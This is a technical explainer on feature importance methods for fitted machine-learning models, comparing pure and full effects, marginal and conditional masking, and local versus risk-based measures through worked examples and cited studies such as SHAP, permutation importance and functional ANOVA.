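# Measuring how features influence a fitted model: pure and full effects, marginal and conditional masking, single predictions and prediction error

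## What does it mean for a feature to influence a fitted model?

Feature importance methods measure how much each input to a machine-learning model matters to the model's output. People use them to decide which measurements are worth collecting, or to learn about the process behind the data. There are dozens of these methods, and they often give different answers about the same model. Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities under the same name.

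*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. A data scientist has 731 days of records from a bicycle rental scheme. She trains a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, to predict daily rentals from 12 features such as temperature, season and wind speed. On data kept out of training, the model accounts for about 90% of the variation in rentals. She ranks the features by two well-known methods. One shuffles a feature's values across the days and records how much worse the predictions get, and the other trains a new model without the feature. The two rankings differ, and she has no obvious way to choose between them.

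In a study by Krishna and colleagues, which Ewald and colleagues cite, practitioners who had to choose between explanation methods tended to go by the year of publication or by whether the output matched what they already believed.

### Models, features and losses

A model here is a function that takes a list of values and returns a prediction. Each item on the list is a feature, such as today's temperature or a patient's age. Training adjusts the function until its predictions fit a set of past cases. The result is a fitted model, written F. An analyst holds F fixed while explaining it.

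A loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction was. For numerical outcomes the usual choice is squared error, so missing by 2 rentals gives a loss of 4 and missing by 4 gives a loss of 16. A single prediction can be good by luck, so people judge a model by its expected loss, or risk, which is the average loss over all possible cases, weighted by how often they occur. Nobody can compute the risk exactly from a finite data set, so the standard estimate is the average loss on cases not used in training.

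Holding F fixed limits the question to one fitted model. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, distinguish this from two other things an importance score might describe: the learning algorithm that produced the model, and the true relationship between the features and the outcome. The shuffling method in the bicycle example describes the fitted model. The retraining method also involves the algorithm, because a new model trained without temperature can make up for its absence by using season more heavily.

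Burk and colleagues warn that a feature can be important without having any causal effect on the outcome. For example, a weather forecast may depend heavily on a barometer reading even though the barometer does not cause rain.

### Hiding inputs and watching the output

In a linear regression, each feature has a coefficient that shows how the model uses it. A neural network or a forest of several hundred trees has no such coefficients. Sometimes the analyst cannot see inside the model at all and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Methods that need only this access are called model-agnostic, and many of them work by withholding a feature and recording what changes.

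Withholding a feature is difficult because most models need every feature to make a prediction, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing*. A forest trained on 12 numbers cannot run on 11, so the analyst has to substitute something for the missing one. Researchers have tried zeros, default values such as grey pixels in a photograph, and blurring. Blurring can leave in information that the analyst meant to remove, since a mountain, for example, is still recognisable when blurred.

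Masking here means hiding features from a model F by averaging its predictions over their values. The analyst picks a set S of features to treat as known and keeps their actual values. She then repeatedly draws values for the hidden features from the data, runs the model on each draw, and averages the predictions. The masked model, F_S, outputs this average. It equals the original model when S contains every feature, and it gives the model's average prediction for every input when S is empty.

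An analyst may want to explain a single prediction or how accurate the predictions are. A value function, which assigns one number to each set of known features, covers both cases. For a single prediction, the number is the masked model's output for that input. For accuracy, it is the negative of the masked model's expected loss, so the value rises when the known features improve the predictions.

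### Four sets of known features

A feature's influence is then a difference: the value with the feature known, minus the value with it hidden. This leaves open what else is known at the time, and with d features there are 2^d possible sets. Pure and full effects sit at the two extremes. The pure effect of feature i is the change in value when i becomes known and nothing else is. The full effect is the change when i becomes known and everything else already is. Together they need the value of only four sets:

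| Known features | Used for |
|---|---|
| None | Pure effect |
| Feature i alone | Pure effect |
| All but i | Full effect |
| All | Full effect |

The values for "none" and "all" are the same for every feature, so an analyst with ten features needs 22 values, compared with 1,024 for every possible set. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) use only these four kinds of set in *GRANITE* to save computing time. The best-known alternative, the Shapley value, averages a feature's contributions over all sets of the other features, so calculating it exactly requires all 1,024 values.

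### Three choices, eight measures

Whether to study a feature alone or alongside the others depends on what the analyst wants to know. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has several biomarkers and a disease to predict. The doctor may want to know whether a biomarker is related to the disease, or whether it is worth measuring once all the other results are known. A biomarker that duplicates another can be strongly related to the disease but not worth measuring if the doctor already has the other result.

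The two effects can have opposite signs. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" to a language model that scores film reviews from negative to positive. They hid words by replacing them with a placeholder. Revealing "but" lowered the score when every other word was hidden and raised it when every other word was visible. This makes sense, because "but" can reverse the meaning of "bad" only when "bad" is visible.

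The analyst also has to decide where the values for the hidden features come from. Marginal masking draws them from their joint distribution, ignoring the known features, while conditional masking draws them from their distribution given the known features. Suppose the season is known to be winter and the temperature is hidden. Marginal masking will sometimes supply a temperature from July, while conditional masking will supply only winter temperatures. Marginal masking can therefore make the model extrapolate to combinations of values that never occur in the data, where its predictions may mean little. Conditional masking avoids such combinations, but because the known features affect which values it draws for the hidden ones, a feature can score highly even if the model never uses it.

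Lastly, measures differ in the quantity they explain. A local measure explains the prediction for one input and does not use the true outcome. A risk-based measure explains the expected loss over the data, so it needs the true outcomes. The two kinds of measure can give different results, because a feature can change the predictions a lot without bringing them closer to the truth.

Two options for each choice make eight measures. The table gives the familiar method nearest to each.

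| Other features | Masking | Local: one prediction | Risk-based: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hidden (pure) | Marginal | Partial dependence plot | Marginal SAGE value function for one feature |
| All hidden (pure) | Conditional | M plot | Conditional SAGE value function for one feature |
| All known (full) | Marginal | ICE curve | Permutation feature importance (PFI) |
| All known (full) | Conditional | PredDiff | Conditional feature importance (CFI) |

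A partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction as one feature varies across its range. An M plot does the same, but the other features take only values that occur with the feature's current value. Subtracting the overall average prediction from either plot gives the pure effect. An ICE curve (individual conditional expectation) shows the prediction for a single case as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The names are misleading, because the M stands for "marginal" although the plot uses conditional masking, and the "conditional" in ICE does not refer to conditional masking. PredDiff, used mostly on image classifiers, compares a prediction with the average prediction when one feature or patch of pixels is hidden and redrawn to fit its surroundings. PFI is the shuffling method from the bicycle example, and CFI redraws the feature given the others instead of shuffling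 it.

Neither of the two pure risk-based cells contains a well-known method. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) combines the values of many sets of features into one score per feature, but the table includes only the part that concerns a single feature, which Ewald and colleagues treat as a separate measure. A closely related method, leave-one-covariate-in, trains a new model on one feature and compares it with a model that has none. Burk and colleagues consider it rarely useful because more appropriate tools exist for checking whether two variables are associated. That may be why the pure risk-based measures have attracted so little attention.

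PFI is only the nearest match, not an identical one, because it usually computes the loss for each shuffled prediction separately, whereas the masked model averages the predictions before the loss is computed. The two results can differ. The classification of ICE is also debatable. Fumagalli and colleagues put it under baseline masking, which replaces a hidden feature with one fixed reference value, while Herbinger and colleagues treat it as a full effect under marginal masking. Comparing the actual prediction with one point on the ICE curve gives the baseline version, and comparing it with the curve's average over the data gives the marginal version.

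### Where the scheme comes from

The idea of sorting methods by a few independent choices comes from Covert and colleagues. They showed that 26 existing methods all simulate removing features, and that three choices fully specify each method: how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises the results. In a companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), they found it remarkable that so many researchers had arrived at the same principle somewhat independently.

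Their list of summaries already included forerunners of full and pure effects, called "remove individual" and "include individual". Of the 26 methods in their grid, several removed a single feature from the complete set. Only one added a single feature to the empty set, and it trained separate models, so none measured the pure effects of one fixed model.

Fumagalli and colleagues supplied the terms pure, partial and full. They combined the removal idea with functional ANOVA, a statistical technique that splits a function into a part for each feature and a part for each combination of features. Beyond what the table above shows, their scheme includes baseline masking, partial effects (the Shapley value), and variance-based measures, which track how much the predictions vary without using the true outcome. This gives 27 combinations for single features, and the scheme also extends to groups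 of features. It does not cover some explanation methods, such as counterfactual explanations, which look for changes to an input that would change the prediction.

Herbinger and colleagues then restated the scheme as three operations in a fixed order. A masking operator turns the model into masked models, a behaviour operator turns those into a value function, and an interaction operator turns the value function into a score for each feature. The restatement mostly tidies the scheme, but it makes it easy to find where two methods disagree. If both score single features for the same behaviour of the same model, they can differ only in masking or in the interaction operator. The choice of masking matters only when features depend on each other, and the choice of interaction operator matters only when the value function has interactions, meaning that one feature's contribution depends on which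 others are known.

### A small example

An artificial model with one correlation and one interaction is enough to separate the measures. It has three features. X1 and X2 each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and the correlation between them is 0.8. X3 is also standard normal and is independent of both. The fitted model is

F(x) = 2·x1 + x1·x3

and the outcome is Y = F(X) plus independent noise with mean zero. No other model could achieve a lower expected squared error on this outcome, so a poor fit cannot be the reason when two measures disagree. The average prediction is 0. Someone who always guessed 0 would have an expected squared error 5 units higher than the model's.

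X1 does most of the work. X3 has no term of its own and only changes how steeply the prediction rises with X1: the slope is 3 when x3 is 1, and 0 when x3 is −2. Take the input where all three features equal 1, for which the model predicts 3. The four sets give the following values for X3:

| Known features | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| X3 alone | 0 |
| X1 and X2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 |

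Learning x3 by itself leaves the average prediction at 0, because X1 is as likely to be negative as positive. Learning x3 after the other two moves the prediction from 2 to 3. The pure effect of X3 on this prediction is therefore 0 and its full effect is 1. Since X3 is independent of the other features, marginal and conditional masking give the same values for both effects.

X2, by contrast, does not appear in the formula, so changing it never changes the output. But because X2 has a 0.8 correlation with X1, someone who knew only X2 could make a fair guess at X1, and therefore at the prediction and the outcome.

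## How is a feature hidden from a model, and why do correlations matter?

Suppose an analyst of the model F(x) = 2·x1 + x1·x3 knows only that x2 is 1. If she fills in X1 and X3 from the whole data set, positive and negative values of X1 cancel out, and the average prediction is 0. If she fills them in only from cases where x2 is 1, X1 averages 0.8 and the average prediction is 1.6. So for the same model and input, the pure effect of X2 is 0 under marginal masking and 1.6 under conditional masking.

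### The formulas

Let x_S stand for the values of the known features and X_−S for the hidden features, which vary at random. E means the average over that random variation. Marginal masking is then

F_S(x) = E[F(x_S, X_−S)]

and conditional masking is

F_S(x) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S],

where the bar means "given that".

For each marginal draw, the analyst copies the values of all the hidden features from one random row of the data, so these features keep their correlations with one another and lose only their correlations with the known features. For conditional masking, she would use only rows that match the known values. Exact matches rarely exist for continuous measurements, so in practice she has to model the conditional distribution first.

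A variant of marginal masking draws each hidden feature's value separately. This also breaks the correlations among the hidden features and makes unrealistic inputs more common. Analysts who took part in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of Shapley explanations in high-stakes settings, nevertheless rated this variant the clearest.

Baseline masking replaces the hidden features with their values in a fixed reference input b, which gives F_S(x) = F(x_S, b_−S). It needs only one run of the model for each set of features, but the result depends heavily on b. A feature whose value equals its reference value gets an effect of zero, however much the model uses it.

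### What correlation adds in a linear model

A linear model with two normally distributed features shows exactly where the two kinds of masking part ways. Let

F(x) = β1·x1 + β2·x2,

where X1 and X2 have means μ1 and μ2, X1 has variance σ1², and the covariance between them is σ12. The average prediction is β1·μ1 + β2·μ2. Suppose that only x1 is known.

Under marginal masking, X2 averages μ2 whatever x1 is, so the masked model is β1·x1 + β2·μ2. Subtracting the average prediction gives the pure effect of X1:

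β1·(x1 − μ1).

Under conditional masking, the average of X2 depends on x1. For normal distributions it is μ2 + (σ12/σ1²)·(x1 − μ1). Putting this in place of μ2 and again subtracting the average prediction gives

β1·(x1 − μ1) + β2·(σ12/σ1²)·(x1 − μ1).

The extra term, which Fumagalli and colleagues also derive, is how much we can learn about X2 from x1, multiplied by the coefficient of X2, which measures how strongly the model uses X2.

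The extra term can reverse the sign of an effect. If β1 = 1 and β2 = −2, and both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, then the pure effect at x1 = 1 is 1 under marginal masking and 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 under conditional masking. Both numbers are correct, because raising x1 with x2 fixed raises the prediction, but cases with a high x1 usually have a high x2 as well, and their predictions are lower on average.

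Herbinger and colleagues give a formula for the gap between marginal and conditional masking that holds for any model. For each marginal draw of the hidden features, let w be how many times as likely those values are given the known features as they are without them. The gap is the average of (w − 1) times the model's output over these draws. If the known and hidden features are independent, w is always 1 and the gap is zero.

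Marginal and conditional masking can give the same effect even when features are correlated. In the small example, the pure effect of X1 is 2·x1 under both, because X1 is correlated only with X2, which the model does not use.

### Marginal masking and predictions where there is no data

The main drawback of marginal masking is that it makes the model extrapolate. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) illustrates this with 200 points scattered closely around the line x2 = x1. To find the partial dependence at x1 = 0.3, an analyst combines 0.3 with every value of x2 in the data, including values far from 0.3. Most of these combinations lie where there are no data points. A simple formula of the right form might still predict well there, but we can't expect that of a regression tree or a neural network.

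A counterexample from Ewald and colleagues shows that a feature can get a positive permutation importance even though it carries no information about the outcome. Suppose X1 and X2 are always equal, the outcome Y is independent of both, and the model is F(x) = x1 − x2. The model then predicts 0 for every case that can occur. If X1 and Y are standard normal, its expected squared error is 1. After X1 is shuffled, it no longer matches X2 and the error rises to 3, so X1 gets a permutation importance of 2.

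Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, studied how flexible models behave in such empty regions. They trained models on data where the outcome was x1 plus noise, and x2 was correlated with x1 but did not affect the outcome. A random forest predicts by averaging nearby training points. Far from the data, those points may resemble the input in x2 but not in x1, so the forest's predictions start to depend on x2. For neural networks, the predictions of a hundred networks trained in the same way varied more as the inputs moved away from the data. Linear models avoid both problems because they extend the same flat surface beyond the data.

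In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reran the main simulation of Hooker and his co-authors. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the first five had a weight of 1. In one version all the features were independent, and in the other X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.9. The researchers trained a linear model, a neural network and a random forest on 2,000 cases, computed each feature's importance, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

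With independent features, the correct importance of X1 is 0.167 under either kind of masking. When X1 and X2 are correlated, the correct conditional importance drops to 0.033, because X2 already supplies most of the information in X1. Shuffling X1 freely then gave about the same importance as with independent features for the linear model and the neural network, and a higher importance for the random forest. Redrawing X1 to fit the other features gave values close to 0.033 for the linear model and the network, but more varied results for the forest.

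The correct value is 0.033 for the conditional question. For the marginal question, it is 0.167 at any correlation (twice the squared weight times the feature's variance of 1/12), and two of the three models gave roughly that value. Borgonovo and colleagues take 0.033 as the truth and count the higher values as errors, but only the forest's increase is a sign of extrapolation. Part of that increase may be genuine, since Hooker and colleagues point out that two correlated features give a stronger joint signal, which leads the trees to split on them more often.

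A second test by Borgonovo and colleagues is harder to dispute. They fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of features to house prices in Boston. The regression explained about 92% of the variation in test data, more than the neural network or random forest they compared it with. For one house with a predicted price of 6.0, on a scale where the average is about 22.5, a Shapley method with marginal masking gave the tax rate a contribution of 448. The calculation had used predictions as low as −1,000. The random forest was least affected by extrapolation in this test, although it had fared worst in the simulation. So the harm from extrapolation depends on both the model and the data, and good accuracy on test data does not prevent it.

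### Conditional masking and features the model never uses

Conditional masking avoids these impossible inputs, but it can assign an effect to features that the model doesn't use. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example. The model is F(x) = x1, and X1 and X2 are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. When both are 1, conditioning on x2 alone raises the model's average output from 0.5 to 1, so X2 has a pure effect of 0.5, compared with 0 under marginal masking.

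The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey records of 25,535 people. They left body mass index out of the model. Under marginal masking, body mass index had a Shapley value of zero. Under conditional masking, it received some of the credit, and the other features received less.

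Apley objects to M plots on similar grounds. They combine a feature's effect with those of everything correlated with it, much as a regression does when it omits a relevant variable. He proposes accumulated local effects (ALE) plots instead. For each small step in a feature's value, an ALE plot averages the change in prediction over cases that already have about that value, then adds up these averages. The inputs stay close to real data, and the effects of the correlated features mostly cancel out in each small difference.

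Giving credit to features that a model doesn't use can be useful. Chen and colleagues note that a bank might exclude a sensitive attribute from its model, but the model might still depend on it indirectly through correlated features. Conditional masking can reveal this dependence, although they add that a plain correlation analysis can also find those correlated features.

### The dispute over which masking is right

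The dispute began with SHAP, a widely used software package for computing Shapley values. When Lundberg and Lee introduced it in 2017, they defined the masked model with the conditional formula. That formula is hard to compute, so they assumed the features were independent and approximated it with the marginal formula. Other researchers then disagreed about whether the definition or the approximation was the mistake.

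In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) kept the definition and tried to compute its values more accurately. In a simulation with ten skewed features and a boosted-tree model, SHAP's original method had an average error of 1.182, and their best method reduced it to 0.199. But they measured these errors as distances from the exact conditional values, so the result cannot show that the conditional values are the right target. The experiments by Janzing and colleagues instead favor marginal masking, because they used linear functions and defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is exactly what marginal masking gives for a linear model.

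The causal argument that Janzing and colleagues make is stronger than their experiments. To find out what an input contributes to a program's output, they reason, one should consider setting that input by hand. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers that someone enters into the program. In the world, ageing may raise a person's blood pressure, but typing a different age into a form does not change the number in the blood pressure field. Setting some inputs therefore leaves the others with their usual distribution, which gives the marginal formula:

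E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[F(x_S, X_−S)].

Here Y is the program's output, and "do" means setting a value instead of observing it. The argument relies only on the causal relation between a program's inputs and its output, so it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world.

Defenders of conditional masking reply that setting inputs by hand is informative only where the model behaves sensibly. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested this using outliers with a known cause. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy copy of a single hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features copied the opposite value. A tree-based outlier detector identified all the outliers, and a correct explanation would give the five largest Shapley values to the five reversed features.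 Marginal masking failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest. Conditional masking failed far less often. Marginal masking had mixed features from different points, and the mixtures were also outliers.

This is better evidence than the earlier simulations because the correct answer was defined independently of both masking formulas. But Frye and colleagues knew the exact conditional distributions, which an analyst with real data has to estimate.

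They also argue that two models with identical predictions on all real data should get identical explanations. Conditional masking guarantees this, but marginal masking does not. As an example, they trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to depend less on sex. The two versions agreed on 98.5% of the data. Under marginal masking, the importance of sex fell to zero in the adjusted version, while conditional masking gave similar explanations for both. A company could use such an adjustment to hide a model's bias from an auditor who relies on marginal masking.

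The marginal score of zero was also informative, since the adjusted network made little use of the sex input itself. The bias remained because other features carried the same information. Two models that agree on today's data can also make different predictions later. If X1 and X2 are always equal, the models F(x) = x1 and G(x) = x2 make the same predictions and get the same conditional explanation. If something breaks the link between the features, only F will respond to a change in X1. Marginal masking reveals this difference before the link breaks.

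Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional masking depends on the purpose, since marginal masking is true to the model and conditional masking is true to the data. In the first of two supporting cases, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by marginal rather than conditional masking. Marginal masking therefore suits an applicant who wants to know what to change, although the test favours it by changing the chosen features without changing those correlated with them.

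The second case used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and fitted a lasso, a type of linear regression that tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. Conditional masking recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal masking did, because it also assigned importance to genes that the lasso had dropped. But marginal masking worked about as well when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while conditional masking required six hours of preparatory computation.

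Conditional masking is "true to the data" only to the extent that the model is accurate, because it averages the model's predictions, including its mistakes. Frye and colleagues prove that it recovers the real relationship between features and outcome when the model's predicted probabilities are correct. They checked this on a survey of drug use, where a random forest predicted whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the ten answers and measured how much each answer improved accuracy. The results agreed with conditional masking of the original forest, though a poor model would not have produced this agreement.

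A third approach also sets features by hand, but accounts for how changing one feature would change others in the real world. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), a feature gets credit for its direct effect on the prediction and for any indirect effect through other features that it influences. If age raises blood pressure, age gets credit for part of what blood pressure contributes. This requires causal knowledge that Janzing and his co-authors did not need.

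*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) still described the disagreement as an ongoing debate, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley values state which version they computed. The same advice applies to pure and full effects, since a reader cannot tell from the number alone which one was computed.

### Other meanings of "marginal"

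The names make the literature harder to follow. Chen and colleagues call marginal masking "interventional" and conditional masking "observational", while Frye and colleagues call them "off-manifold" and "on-manifold". The word "marginal" also has several other uses:

- A marginal association is a relationship between one feature and the outcome when one ignores all the other features. Ewald and colleagues call it an unconditional association.
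- A marginal contribution, in game theory, is the change in value when a player joins a group. Shapley values average marginal contributions under either kind of masking.
- A marginal plot, or M plot, takes its name from ignoring the other features, as Apley explains, and not from marginal masking. Some software uses the same name for partial dependence plots, which do use marginal masking.

A feature can matter in one of these senses but not in another. In the small example, X2 has a marginal association with the outcome but no pure effect under marginal masking. In the model x1 − x2, X1 has positive importance under shuffling but no marginal association with the outcome.

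## How does a feature's effect alone differ from its effect alongside the others?

Written as formulas, with v for the value function, the pure and full effects of feature i are

pure effect = v(i) − v(none)

full effect = v(all) − v(all but i)

These formulas work for any value function v. If v is the variance of the masked model's output, they give the variance-based measures. We can see why the two effects differ by splitting v into parts that belong to single features and parts that belong to groups of features.

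### Splitting a model into main effects and interactions

Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) splits the model itself in this way. With two features, the result is

F(x) = f_0 + f_1(x1) + f_2(x2) + f_12(x1, x2).

The constant f_0 is the average prediction. The functions f_1 and f_2 are main effects, and f_12 is an interaction. Wassily Hoeffding introduced this decomposition in 1948 for independent inputs. It starts with the smallest sets and subtracts what they already account for:

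f_1(x1) = F_1(x) − f_0

f_12(x1, x2) = F(x) − f_1(x1) − f_2(x2) − f_0

Here F_1 is the masked model when only x1 is known. If the features are independent, every function except the constant averages to zero and no two are correlated, so their variances add up to the variance of the model's predictions.

The Möbius transform applies the same subtraction to a value function. Its terms for two features are

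m(1) = v(1) − v(none)

m(1,2) = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none).

In general, m(S) is the sum of (−1)^(|S|−|T|)·v(T) over every set T contained in S, where |S| is the number of features in S. Conversely, v(S) is the sum of m(T) over every set T contained in S. In game theory, m(S) is the amount a group produces together beyond what its smaller subgroups produce. When v is the prediction for a single input x, m(S) is f_S(x). A term for two or more features is called a joint term.

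### Which terms each effect contains

The value v(i) is m(none) + m(i), and v(none) is m(none). Subtracting v(none) from v(i) leaves m(i), so the pure effect of feature i is only its main term.

The full effect of feature i is v(all) minus v(all but i). Since v(all) is the sum of every term and v(all but i) is the sum of every term that does not involve i, the difference is m(i) plus every joint term that involves i. The full and pure effects differ by the sum of those joint terms. Herbinger and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers the Shapley value, which divides each joint term equally among its features. If a feature has no joint terms, its pure effect, full effect and Shapley value are equal.

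Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate this with three independent standard normal features and the model

F(x) = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3.

Because every feature has mean zero, each term of the formula is also one term of the decomposition. The effects of X1 give these terms the following weights:

| Term | Pure effect of X1 | Full effect of X1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 |
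| x1·x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x1·x2·x3 | 0 | 1 |

When all three features equal 1, the pure effect of X1 is 1 and its full effect is 3. If x2 changes to −2, the pure effect is still 1, but the full effect becomes 1 − 2 − 2 = −3.

Neither the pure effects nor the full effects add up to the prediction. When all three features equal 1, the model predicts 5 and the average prediction is 0. The pure effects add up to 3 because they leave out both interactions. The full effects of 3, 3 and 2 add up to 8 because they count x1·x2 twice and x1·x2·x3 three times.

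The variance-based versions are easier to compare. Each of the five terms has a variance of 1, so X1 has a pure effect of 1 and a full effect of 3, out of a total variance of 5. Dividing these effects by the total variance gives the first-order and total Sobol' indices. When the features are independent, each Möbius term of this value function is a variance and can't be negative, so the full effect is always at least as large as the pure effect. For a single prediction, an interaction can be negative, so the full effect can be smaller than the pure effect.

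### Features that matter only in combination

A feature's pure and full effects differ most when the model consists only of an interaction. Let F(x) = x1·x2, where X1 and X2 are independent and have mean zero. Given only x1, the average prediction is x1 times the mean of X2, which is 0, so the pure effect of X1 is always 0. Its full effect is x1·x2, which is 6 at x1 = 2 and x2 = 3. The same is true of X2. X3 had a pure effect of 0 and a full effect of 1 in the earlier example for the same reason.

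Poker hands are close to a real example of this. A pair or a flush depends on how the cards match, so you can tell very little about the hand from a single card. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, trained a neural network to classify poker hands from the suits and ranks of five cards. Together, the main effects of all the features accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in its output. Cards from a shuffled deck are almost independent, so the pure effects were also close to zero. Someone who looked only at pure effects might wrongly conclude that the network ignored the cards.

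A feature's pure effect can be zero because large effects cancel out. Herbinger and colleagues consider a model containing the term 3·x1·x2, where X2 is equally likely to be −1 or 1. The pure effect of X1 is zero over all cases, but its pure and full effects are both 3·x1 among cases where x2 is 1, and both −3·x1 where x2 is −1.

The cancellation also depends on where the features are centred. Suppose X2 has mean 3 instead of 0. The product can then be written as

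x1·x2 = 3·x1 + x1·(x2 − 3),

and the pure effect of X1 is 3·x1. The formula of the model has not changed, but part of the product now counts as a main effect. So we can't tell how large an interaction is from the model's formula alone.

### What correlation changes under marginal masking

The algebra above holds for correlated features too. The pure effect is still m(i), and the full effect still adds the joint terms. But correlation changes what these terms mean, in a way that depends on the kind of masking.

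Marginal masking causes fewer complications than conditional masking. If a model has no interactions, marginal masking introduces no joint terms when it is used to explain the model's predictions. For example, if F(x) = x1 + x2 and both features have mean zero, the pure and full effects of X1 are both x1, whatever the correlation between the features.

Products of correlated features are less straightforward. Suppose F(x) = x1·x2, where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. When neither value is known, the features keep their correlation, and the average product is 0.8. When x1 is known, the correlation disappears, and the average product is 0. The pure effect of X1 is therefore −0.8 for every value of x1, while the full effect is still x1·x2. Fumagalli and colleagues derive this constant shift in the pure effect for any linear model with a product term.

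### Why a full effect can be smaller than a pure effect

Conditional masking changes more. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, use the model F(x) = x1 + x2, where both features are standard normal and have a positive correlation ρ. By the earlier formula for linear models, the average prediction given x1 is (1 + ρ)·x1. The terms of the decomposition are

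- (1 + ρ)·x1 for X1,
- (1 + ρ)·x2 for X2,
- −ρ·(x1 + x2) for the pair.

The decomposition has a joint term even though the model has no interaction. The two main terms count the shared information twice, and the joint term subtracts the excess. The pure effect of X1 is (1 + ρ)·x1, and its full effect is x1 − ρ·x2. If both features equal 1 and ρ is 0.9, the pure effect is 1.9 and the full effect is 0.1.

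The variance-based effects show the same reversal across all cases. As shares of the total variance, they are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2:

| Correlation | Pure effect of X1 | Full effect of X1 | Joint term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | −50% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5% | −90% |

The joint term can be negative here because it is no longer a variance, but the pure and full effects still have clear meanings. The pure effect is the share of the variance that the best function of X1 alone can reproduce. Hart and Gremaud show that the full effect is the share that the best approximation without X1 loses. When the correlation is 0.9, x1 and x2 each predict the output well alone, so leaving one out loses little of the variance.

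Hart and Gremaud warn that two correlated features can each have a small full effect while the pair has a large one. In this example, each feature has a full effect of 5% and the pair has a full effect of 100%. An analyst who drops every feature with a small full effect could therefore drop both and lose all the information.

*Sobol' indices for problems defined in non-rectangular domains* (2016) similarly explains the reversal by noting that the first-order index includes the contribution of the dependence between features, while the total index excludes it. The names pure and full are therefore misleading under conditional masking, because a pure effect includes any information the feature carries about the others, and a full effect includes only what the others leave unexplained.

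Fumagalli and colleagues show how far this can go. They used four standard normal features, with the same correlation between every pair, and the model

F(x) = 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3.

Although X4 does not appear in the formula, all four features had about equally high pure effects under conditional masking when the correlation was 0.9 and every feature equaled 1. The exact pure effects are about 6.5 for X1 and 6.4 for X4, while the full effects are only 0.14 and 0.

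If a model has interactions and its features are correlated, each joint term reflects both. Interactions often make the full effect larger than the pure effect, while overlap between features makes it smaller, and these two influences can cancel exactly. For example, in the model F(x) = x1 + x2 + √6·x1·x2, with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.5, the pure and full effects of X1 under conditional masking are both half of the total variance. Equal pure and full effects therefore do not show that a model has no interactions or that its features are independent. Separating the two influences in real data requires further comparisons.

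### Decompositions for correlated features

Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007 extended functional ANOVA to correlated features by changing the rule that defines its terms. The terms must still add up to the model, and each term must be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features. For example, the interaction f_12 must average to zero at every value of x1 and at every value of x2, but the main effects f_1 and f_2 may be correlated with each other. When the features are independent, this rule gives Hoeffding's original decomposition.

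For the model x1 + x2, the new rule gives the main effects x1 and x2 and no interaction, at any correlation short of 1. In general, Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, explains that a term is zero whenever smaller terms are enough to reproduce the model. He also shows how the new main effects relate to conditional masking. With two features, the average prediction given x1, minus the constant, is

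f_1(x1) + E[f_2(X2) | x1].

The conditional pure effect of X1 is its main effect plus the expected main effect of X2 given x1. In the model x1 + x2, these two parts are x1 and ρ·x1.

This separation also keeps unused features out of the decomposition. Bénard worked out the exact decompositions of sin(2π·x1) + x1·x2 + x3·x4 for six normal features with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. Conditional masking gave every set of features a non-zero term, including sets that contained X5 or X6, which the function doesn't use. Under Stone and Hooker's rule, all the terms involving X5 or X6 were zero.

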